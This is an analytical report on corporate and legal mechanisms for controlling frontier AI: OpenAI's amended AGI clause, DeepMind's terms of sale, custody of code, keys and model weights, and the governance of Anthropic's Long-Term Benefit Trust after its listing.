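The April 2026 terms appear to be still in force as of December 2026. It is hard to establish whether they retain any safety function. The announcement does not mention the expert panel, the guardrails for models built after AGI, the computing limits or the research methods. Since it describes an amendment and not a new contract, some of those provisions may still bind the companies. But outsiders cannot check, and "appropriate safety guardrails" was never a published standard they could apply. No public term now takes a model away from Microsoft for becoming too capable. OpenAI's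 remaining public check is its foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company and has no connection with the licence.

On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the amendment, Brockman told a briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch*. One executive's opinion would not have triggered the old clause, which required a decision by the board, but it would have made the board's silence much harder to explain.

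### DeepMind's terms of sale

DeepMind faced a harder version of the same problem, because Google would own it outright. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London laboratory in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked for two safety terms: that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and that it set up an ethics board. Hassabis later confirmed both terms in interviews.

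The first term works like a field-of-use clause in a licence, except that the party making the promise controls the party receiving it. If Google broke the promise, DeepMind's managers would have to take action against the company that employed them and could replace them. The wording has never been made public, so it is unclear whether the promise had an end date or covered technology DeepMind developed jointly with the rest of Google. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Those principles were separate from the terms of sale, but the change suggests that an owner's promise gives little protection once the owner's view of its business has changed.

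The ethics board was meant to be the custodian. Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed sources. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), published in The Economist's 1843 magazine, Hal Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. One source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing for keeping control of its most valuable and potentially most dangerous work. Another said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

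If Hodson's sources were right, the agreement went further than OpenAI's exclusion, because Microsoft would have lost only its claim to AGI and kept its own business, while Google would have owned a company whose main product it did not control. No court has tested whether the agreement was enforceable, and DeepMind never declared that it had built AGI.

According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), a board that included outsiders met in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, with Musk present, and then lapsed. People who understand advanced AI well enough to supervise a laboratory often have a stake in a rival, and Musk had such a conflict of interest. In November 2015 he was discussing with Altman what to call the laboratory that became OpenAI. He suggested "Freemind" to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to exhibits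 collected by The Verge.

### The plan for a "global interest company"

DeepMind's founders then tried to change who owned the laboratory, arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Olson covered the attempt in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (The Wall Street Journal, May 2021) and again in her book, relying largely on people familiar with the talks. Among other ideas, the founders considered a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. DeepMind would become what they called a "global interest company", with its own board and a duty to the wider world, and would license its technology to Google.

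On paper, this would have fixed the main flaw in the 2014 terms. DeepMind would have owned the technology, and Google would have had only the rights the licence gave it. The licence could have excluded AGI or military uses, and a board that Google did not appoint could have sued over a breach.

Money was the obvious difficulty. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Nearly all its revenue came from other companies in the Google group. A separate DeepMind would have needed Google to give up ownership and still pay, as a customer, for research that might take decades. Google had little commercial reason to agree, because it could already use everything DeepMind produced and the only real risk in refusing was that the founders and their staff would leave.

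The talks ended in April 2021. According to Olson's sources, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The merger would have made it difficult to decide which technology a separate DeepMind should own.

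### Could a better clause have worked?

Part of the problem was poor drafting. AGI is a bad contractual trigger because people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the term applies. The executives who had staked billions on the term also had doubts about it. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and in February that year Nadella had been dismissive of companies claiming to have reached an AGI milestone, as The Decoder recounts.

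A contract could instead exclude models based on a measured danger, such as any model that enables biology students to complete a set list of steps towards making a virus, as judged by a named laboratory. Two honest examiners would usually reach the same answer. But a narrow test misses dangers its drafters did not foresee, and a developer can stop training just below the threshold. Computing power is even easier to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train stronger models with less of it. A workable clause would probably need several such triggers and a procedure for updating them, and each update would give the parties a chance to weaken the clause.

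Choosing who decides when a licence ends is also partly a drafting problem. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, but its decision would also have settled a commercial dispute to which OpenAI was a party. Microsoft had some informal say over who sat on the board. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, he and other insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and a third person, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. He testified that the board could have ignored him, but Microsoft was still commenting on the people who would decide when its own licence ended. An outside panel avoids this if somebody else picks and pays its members and lets them open an inquiry without waiting for the company to ask.

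The two parties to a contract can always agree to change it, however it is worded. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent in 2025 and had committed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, drew that figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. This mutual dependence gave both companies a reason to get rid of the exclusion, even though neither could dictate terms. Microsoft wanted to know that its products would still work in 2030, OpenAI wanted freedom to sell through other clouds, and an unpredictable clause about AGI made both harder. OpenAI could therefore trade away an exclusion that existed to benefit people who had no part in the negotiations.

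An exclusion would last longer if a third party had to approve any change to it. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that wanted the deal, so it was not a third party, and its board unanimously approved the terms of the October 2025 restructuring. No outside body is known to have had a right to object at DeepMind.

Even an exclusion that nobody can amend removes only the legal right to use a model. Microsoft's licence covers model weights, and the company has run OpenAI's systems in its own data centres for years. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* mentions reports that Microsoft engineers once downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedures the companies had agreed on. If OpenAI had declared AGI under the original contract, it might have had to ask a court to make Microsoft stop using files already on Microsoft's computers.

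## Custody of code, keys and model weights

Custody reverses the position Microsoft had with OpenAI's files. A separate body holds the files, or the key to them, so it can refuse access first and go to court later. Refusal has little effect if the company has another copy.

### How custody works

In source-code escrow, an agent stores a copy of a program's source code, the version engineers can read and change. Customers usually ask for it because they fear a small supplier will fail.

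1. The supplier, the customer and the agent sign a contract that lists the release conditions, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to fix serious faults.
2. The supplier deposits the code and the instructions for building the program, and makes a new deposit after each major update.
3. The agent checks the deposit, ideally by building a working program from it.
4. If the customer believes a release condition has occurred, it notifies the agent, who gives the supplier a set period to object.
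5. If the supplier does not object, or loses the dispute, the agent gives the customer a copy for maintaining its own systems.

Escrow would fill the gap that bankruptcy law leaves, because Dunmore's own engineers could update the monitor from the deposited code if Ashby went bankrupt. But loose release conditions would weaken Ashby, because Dunmore might get the code during a dispute about safety. The escrow agent only applies the conditions in the contract and won't judge whether a launch is safe.

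Splitting a key gives several parties a say in each use.

1. Dunmore encrypts the new model's weights, which makes the files useless without a key.
2. Software divides the key into shares, sends each share to a different party and deletes the original.
3. When Dunmore wants to start the model, the holders who agree submit their shares.
4. If there are enough shares, a machine rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.

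In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders must agree. The software picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x, and hands out the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the key, which is the line's value at x = 0. A holder with one point can draw a line through it to any value, so cannot tell what the key is. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require k holders, the software uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line.

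Who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. If Dunmore, Ashby and Dunmore's cloud supplier each hold one share of the key and any two shares are enough, Dunmore and the supplier can start the model over Ashby's objection. Requiring all three shares gives Ashby a veto, but then losing one share locks everybody out. The scheme controls only decryption. Unless special hardware hides the decrypted weights from whoever runs the machine, that operator can copy them, and anyone with the copy can use it without a key.

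A trusted host has more control because it runs the product itself.

1. The developer sends its source code to the host.
2. The host inspects the code for faults and hidden functions.
3. The host builds the program from the code it inspected, so the developer cannot substitute another version.
4. The host runs the program on its own servers, where it decides who can log in and watches what data leaves.
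5. Every update goes through the same steps.

### Foreign-owned defence contractors

A foreign company can own an American business that does classified work if US citizens with security clearance control the sensitive part. Under a Department of Defense rule (2014), the aim is to cancel foreign influence or reduce it to an acceptable level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the agreements used for this.

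A proxy agreement shuts the foreign parent out almost completely. Three US citizens with no earlier connection to either company become directors of the contractor and vote the parent's shares. They elect the other directors and run the business without instructions from the parent, which may not make routine visits. The contractor must also have the organisation and finances to survive as an independent business. A voting trust works in nearly the same way, but the parent also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees.

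Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps its votes and a place on the board. The board includes three outside directors and one or two representatives of the parent. The outside directors must outnumber the representatives, according to 2023 slides hosted by the defence industry association NDIA. A separate committee, which excludes the parent's representatives, oversees classified and export-controlled work.

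| | Proxy agreement | Special security agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes the parent's shares | Three proxy holders | The parent |
| Parent's representatives on the board | None | One or two, without clearance |
| Access to the most sensitive secrets | No extra limit | May require a finding that access will not harm national security |
| What the parent can still decide | Whether to approve major asset sales, mergers, pledges of stock, dissolution or bankruptcy | Ordinary ownership matters, monitored by the outside directors |

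A contractor may see less when its parent keeps more influence. Both agreements expire after five years, and DCSA reviews compliance annually. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, proxy holders and outside directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, consistent with US national security. They therefore have two loyalties, like the directors of a public benefit corporation.

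Decades of use are weak evidence that these agreements prevent leaks, since a leak of classified information may never become public. Their main advantage is that the government approves the custodians and can withdraw the clearance the contractor needs to keep its classified contracts. Ashby has no comparable power over Dunmore. Defence contractors can also put sensitive work in a separate company with its own staff and email system. Dunmore would find that much harder, because its researchers, product engineers and safety testers all need the same model.

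### TikTok's US joint venture

In 2024, Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. ByteDance had already proposed a form of custody called Project Texas, which included data storage in the United States, an independent board and code inspections by US officials. Fortune (2026) reported that this did not satisfy politicians, and that the deal completed in January 2026 differed from it mainly in ownership.

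Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance has the largest single stake, at 19.9 percent. Affiliates of its existing investors own another 30.1 percent, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. ByteDance and these affiliates together own half the company, but most of its seven directors are to be American.

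ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm, which picks the videos each user sees, and licenses it to the joint venture. Caixin Global (2025) links this arrangement to Chinese limits on exporting technology. Fortune's *Larry Ellison’s Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025) reported that White House officials had said Oracle would license a copy. In the final deal, according to the venture's announcement, published by Silver Lake, Oracle instead hosts the algorithm in its US cloud and helps check the source code continuously. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and decides what content to remove. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls, kept advertising and e-commerce in the United States.

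Senator Edward Markey questioned most of this in a letter to the venture's president, even though he had opposed the 2024 law and wanted TikTok to stay online. Markey (2026) argues that a continuing licence is the kind of operational relationship with ByteDance that Congress meant to end. He also doubts that anyone can inspect the code properly. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines, and Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years, or about 1.8 million lines a day. A Justice Department official made Oracle's estimate public while defending the law in court, and so had reason to stress the difficulty. But more staff would not solve another problem the official raised, which is that reviewers could not be sure whether a feature served ordinary commercial purposes or malicious ones.

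Updates create another problem. In a scenario Markey describes, ByteDance hides a malicious change in an urgent security fix, and the venture must either install the fix unchecked or leave users exposed while it reads the code. Retraining could help, because much of a recommendation system's behaviour comes from its training data rather than its code. However, the venture had not said whether it would retrain the whole system or only parts.

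Markey also asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep overseeing it, and what data would flow back to ByteDance. The answers determine how much custody the venture has. If ByteDance writes each new version, Oracle guards a copy that soon goes out of date. Oracle also has a conflict of interest, since it would inspect code for a company it partly owns, and a finding that took TikTok offline would reduce the value of its stake.

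### Nonprofit custodians in AI

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that acquires safety software and gives it away. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed it in 2025, and it started with $28 million. ROOST bought technology from a startup called Cove and made it open source, and it helped Discord release its own tools. ROOST says one of the resulting programs, Osprey, processes more than 50 million events a day for platforms such as Bluesky.

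OpenAI used the same route to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against whatever policy its user writes. *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, published by the nonprofit ROOST, promises that the technology "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This protects small platforms from a supplier that raises its prices or shuts down, but it also means that ROOST cannot take the model away from a company that uses it badly. The arrangement does not affect OpenAI's decisions about its own products. When OpenAI published safety policies for teenagers through ROOST, it noted that they did not reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards. ROOST may have more influence as a tester. In November 2026 it announced independent research into how accurately different tools detect child sexual abuse material, and a supplier could lose customers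 over a bad result.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wanted a custodian with much tighter control. Its programme aimed to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and release only narrower products with mathematical guarantees of safety. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single nonprofit that would develop and hold the machine-learning technology. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. A company could create an affiliated nonprofit, but only with a separate board and legal structure.

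The board's sole mission would be to make sure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity. Applicants had to explain how they would make the nonprofit form as hard as possible to change and stop the intellectual property from leaving through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. They also had to explain how they would obtain computing power without compromising the board. At least £3.6 million had to come from other funders. In an earlier outline, ARIA expected the organisation to protect most inventions as trade secrets, which suits a custodian because patenting an invention makes its workings public.

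ARIA funded up to five teams to write full proposals, then cancelled the competition without choosing an organisation. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had thought it more likely than not that no team would win. Ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities he needed to arrive anyway. The programme now builds open-source tools for proving that software is correct. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* also says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA's governance design therefore remains untested. The reason for the cancellation still matters to any custodian, because holding a technology does not restrict people who can get an equivalent elsewhere.

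LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, may come closest to Ashby's role. It is developing Scientist AI, a model meant to make honest predictions without having goals of its own. The model could serve as a guardrail by checking what other companies' AI agents are about to do. LawZero does not appear to have published terms for licensing this guardrail or keeping it in custody. In January 2026, Bengio said that difficult decisions about whom to work with and how to share the work still lay ahead (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Six months later, a LawZero vice-president still saw "multiple pathways" for the technology's use (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). The immediate goal was a tool that could be attached to existing models.

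LawZero would probably find it easier than most suppliers to refuse a customer. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought its product. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, part of which will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero now depends heavily on these two governments, though it says its nonprofit form insulates it from market and government pressures. In July, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies whose models LawZero hopes to check. Its six-member board includes Bengio and the head of Mila, the institute where LawZero began (LawZero, 2026).

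### Custody of model weights

Suppose Ashby held the only usable copy of Dunmore's new weights. Dunmore could not launch in March without Ashby's help, even if its investors pushed for it. It also could not sell the weights to a careless buyer or publish them online, which would be irreversible. A thief who broke into Dunmore's network would not find the weights there, but Ashby would become the target and would need better security than Dunmore had.

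Ashby cannot easily make sure that its copy is the only one. Dunmore trains the model on computers it owns or rents, so it has the weights first, as well as any versions it saved during training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can copy it in under 15 minutes. Ashby has no reliable way to prove that nobody made a copy. Even if Dunmore kept no copy, it would still have the data and methods to train the model again. Ashby could solve most of these problems by controlling the computers throughout training, but it would then be running much of Dunmore's business.

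Ashby faces the same choice over frequent updates that Markey described at TikTok, because each round of further training produces new weights. If Ashby tests every version thoroughly, urgent repairs have to wait, and if it approves them all quickly, it is storing the weights without really checking them. Inspection is also harder than at TikTok because weights are numbers that nobody can read like source code, so Ashby would have to rely on tests of how the model behaves.

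Running the model for customers is also expensive and can take whole data centres. If Ashby rented them from a cloud company, that company would have the weights too, and it might be one of Dunmore's investors. If Ashby let Dunmore's servers decrypt the weights, Dunmore could copy them. A cheaper option would be for Ashby to hold only a signing key, with servers set to load only models that carry its digital signature. Signing needs very little computing power, but whoever runs the servers could switch off the check unless the chips themselves enforced it.

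It is unclear whether any frontier developer has given an independent body custody of its weights. Microsoft holds OpenAI's weights, but for its own business. Anthropic said in 2025 that two people must authorise access to its weights, which divides control among its own staff. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors receives notice before the company transfers a capable model, but does not hold the weights.

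According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also decided alone who would get Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, when it restricted access in April 2026. It started with a group of American technology firms. Some people praised its caution, while businesses and governments outside the group pleaded for access to protect their own systems. An outside custodian would have had no stake in Anthropic's sales, but it would have faced the same choice about whom to admit, and those it turned away could have questioned its authority to decide.

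## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), has a single share in the company, which earns nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust holds no key, model weights or licence. This arrangement avoids the main technical problem with custody, because a board can postpone a launch no matter who has copies of the weights. But the trustees' influence is indirect, because they choose directors who supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to test a model and when to release it.

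### The 2023 design

The trust grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. Company leaders and outside lawyers spent the next two years looking for weaknesses in the plan, and Anthropic announced the finished version in 2023.

The company's argument started from externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal creates for people outside it. Someone who catches a virus made with an AI company's model, unlike a customer, never had the chance to refuse a bad contract with the company. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let its directors consider such people but gave them little incentive to do so. The trust was meant to add that incentive by making most directors depend on people with no financial stake in the company for their seats.

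*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, is an insiders' account, since all three advised Anthropic on the trust's design. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with five voting trustees and a Delaware trust institution that handles a few administrative tasks. The trustees must use their powers to hold Anthropic to its duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance competing interests.

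Trustees own no Anthropic shares and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Under the design, trustees elect their own successors, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each choice and consider their views. The short terms let trustees drop a colleague who neglects the job without proving misconduct, but also make it easy to drop one who is merely awkward. That is a drawback because the trustees may one day have to oppose the company.

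The trust gained power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising targets. It was to have a majority within four years even if Anthropic missed those targets. Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors at the same time. The company said it started slowly because a young company works best with few people to consult, and because an experimental structure might need correcting before it had much power. The drawback was that the trust could not control the board during years in which Anthropic grew from a startup into one of the leading AI developers.

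The trustees may ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or when the expense would clearly exceed any benefit to the trust. The trustees' formal rights are broad, but they still rely mainly on the company for information about it, and they have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it.

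Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare decisions with very large consequences, and did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business. For example, they could make sure that executives had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hackers working for foreign governments, instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

### Who votes at the listed company

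Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in Anthropic's public offering, which closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The shares gave buyers very little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set the share price, lists five classes of common share.

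| Anthropic class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
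| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes most directors | None |

Class F and Class T control different votes. The founders' 50.1 percent decides general shareholder questions and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust has no say in those matters but picks most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were shares of a single vote. Some business partners that hold Class N shares, such as Amazon and Google, are also suppliers.

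The founders have more than 50.1 percent of general votes, because they own ordinary shares too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. He also reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, which adds about five points and brings their share of the vote to around 55 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but this would hardly affect their control, since Class F keeps its 50.1 percent however few other shares they own.

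The listing also changed who elects the three directors outside the trust's control. Previously, common shareholders elected two of them, and preferred shareholders, who were outside investors, elected the third. Now the founders' share normally decides all three elections, and outside investors no longer have a seat of their own to fill.

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. It therefore stays in force if four founders leave, and two of the remaining three could then direct more than half of the general vote.

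Once Class F lapses, ordinary shareholders will decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies have often used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one election. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer could not win a majority of seats anyway while the trust elected four of the seven. The staggered terms would matter most if the trust's share disappeared as well. Directors would then still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but nobody independent of investors would choose them.

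Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. "Run" is probably too strong, because the trustees have no authority over management, but no single shareholder would still be guaranteed a majority of general votes.

Nasdaq's rules define a "controlled company" as one in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's control of the board, and is therefore exempt from some of the usual requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trust's control was intended to make the board more independent of investors, but it also allows an executive to help oversee the board's membership. Daniela Amodei cannot,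 however, elect the directors whose seats the trust fills.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both appear to hold seats that the trust fills. A committee of two can examine safety questions more closely than a full board, but it could stop a release only if the board or the charter gave it that power, and neither Reuters nor the prospectus cover mentions such a power.

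### Four votes against three

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held each of the seven board seats on 7 October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two common shareholders' seats, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred shareholders' seat. Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings held three of the four seats the trust elects. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

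To see why one empty seat matters, suppose Anthropic's executives want to launch a model in March and the trust's directors want six more weeks of testing. Under the safety policy described earlier, the executives can launch unless the board intervenes, so the directors who want a delay have to win a vote.

| Board | For the delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors, and the trust's four agree | 4 | 3 | Delay |
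| Seven directors, and one of the trust's four dissents | 3 | 4 | Launch |
| One trust seat empty, and the remaining three agree | 3 | 3 | Chief executive breaks the tie |
| One trust seat empty, and one other director joins the three | 4 | 2 | Delay |

In October, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in it. On an evenly split board, that gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote about his own launch. A tied motion normally fails, so the three directors opposed to a delay could have blocked it without the rule. But the rule also let them pass their own proposals, such as a new contract or a larger budget, over the objections of every director the trust had chosen. In a vote to dismiss Amodei, his conflict of interest would presumably have stopped him from breaking the tie, though a 3–3 vote would ordinarily have defeated the motion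 anyway.

It is unclear whether the vacancy or the tie rule survived the listing. The tie rule was in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, which loops expected the company to amend again just before the offering closed. The November prospectus refers to a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That count includes empty seats, so the statement would be accurate even if the trust's fourth seat were still vacant.

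The example also assumes that directors vote in blocs, but the trust cannot tell its directors how to vote. Hastings might decide that six weeks of testing is a waste of time. Razavi might support the delay because a disaster would hurt the investors who elected her. The trust is most likely to win with a full board, where its directors need no other votes if they all vote together.

For matters listed in an unpublished agreement, earlier versions of the certificate required approval from either 61 percent of directors or the director elected by investors. The trust's directors would have needed another director's support, because four directors out of seven make 57 percent and three out of five make 60 percent. The September 2026 certificate no longer contained this rule, though loops thought another unpublished agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

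### Notice, advice and consent

The trustees have little formal power beyond electing directors. According to Popular AI's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management or setting strategy. When the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic said the trust advises both the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Executives can ignore this advice, but it carries more weight because the trustees elect most of the board they answer to.

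The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to respond through the board. If Anthropic planned to give a model's weights to a partner, the trustees could explain their objections to their four directors, who could vote to stop the transfer. If one of the four disagreed, the trustees could elect a replacement. These steps take time, so a month's notice is much more useful than a day's.

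Some reports say the trust has a stronger power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can block important decisions. This may refer to its influence through the board, or to a term in an agreement that Anthropic had not published. The designers' account mentions notice but no general veto. The clearest consent right known from before the listing protected the trust itself. Under the certificate, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary shares without its consent.

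### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 design provided three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders (a set proportion well above half) could make a change without the trustees' consent.

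Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". The company wanted the trust to be hard to dismantle when the stakes were high, but thought such a new structure was unlikely to be right at the first attempt. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects shareholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power, but neither the company nor its lawyers said how large it would be.

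The certificate in force in October 2026 contained no such override, so loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz then concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. At first sight this conflicts with the table of share classes, in which the founders' share plays no part in choosing the trust's directors and employees vote only on limited matters.

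The accounts are compatible if those limited matters include changes to the trust's own powers. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. If this reading is right, the founders and employees cannot reject a director the trust has elected or reverse a board vote, but they can take the rarer and more drastic step of rewriting the rules that let the trust elect directors.

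It is hard to establish what majority this now takes. The founders would start with a large advantage if Class F counted towards the total. With about 55 percent of general votes already, they would need about 12 more points to reach a hypothetical two-thirds threshold, or roughly a quarter of the votes held by everyone else. At a threshold of 85 percent, also hypothetical, they would need two-thirds of everyone else's votes. Outside shareholders have only about 45 percent between them, so they could not reach any supermajority without the founders.

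The listing therefore seems to have made the trust safer from outside investors but not from the founders. In 2023, the obvious danger was that investors would remove trustees who cost them money. Now investors would need the founders' help to do so. But the founders run the company the trust is meant to check, and employees, many of whom own shares, would have their own reasons to resist an expensive delay. An override that needs both founders and employees is still better than one that needs only the founders, because employees who care about safety could refuse to support it.

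The LTBT has no beneficiaries who could sue a negligent trustee, so its agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The designers do not give the minimum stake or period in their account. If the minimum were 1 percent, a group would need shares worth about $15 billion at the estimated listing value. The agreement does not give the right to people without shares, including those a dangerous model might harm. Shareholders are also more likely to sue trustees who hurt profits than trustees who do nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit may encourage the trustees to be passive. Different rules apply to enforcing the company's own public benefit duties.

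Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and prospectus are public, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate Voting Agreement, to which the trust appeared to be a party, was public. The Voting Agreement might even oblige the trust to appoint directors in a certain way, according to loops, who also thought the listing might make both documents public. The trust agreement is the document most likely to show who can override the trust and by what majority, but it is unclear whether the full text has been published.

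### Appointments and delays

The trust has used its main power several times, but its directors have rarely been a majority of the sitting board. It elected Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, and Kreps left in May after about two years on the board. On loops' account of the seats, the trust's directors can have outnumbered the others only between those two events, which were less than seven weeks apart. Before and after that, they appear to have held at most half the occupied seats.

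The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by electing a replacement for Kreps, but the seat was still empty more than four months later. There may be good reasons for the delay. Kreps presumably resigned over a conflict of interest, and many people who understand the AI industry well enough to supervise Anthropic have a stake in one of its customers, suppliers or rivals. A company preparing for a huge flotation also has to vet new directors carefully. But a vacancy weakens this trust more than it would most shareholders, because the trust's majority depends on a single seat.

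Two of the trust's five seats were vacant until October 2026, when the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs took one of them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the other had been empty since August, when Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The trust is supposed to prevent deadlock on Anthropic's board, but with four trustees it could split two against two.

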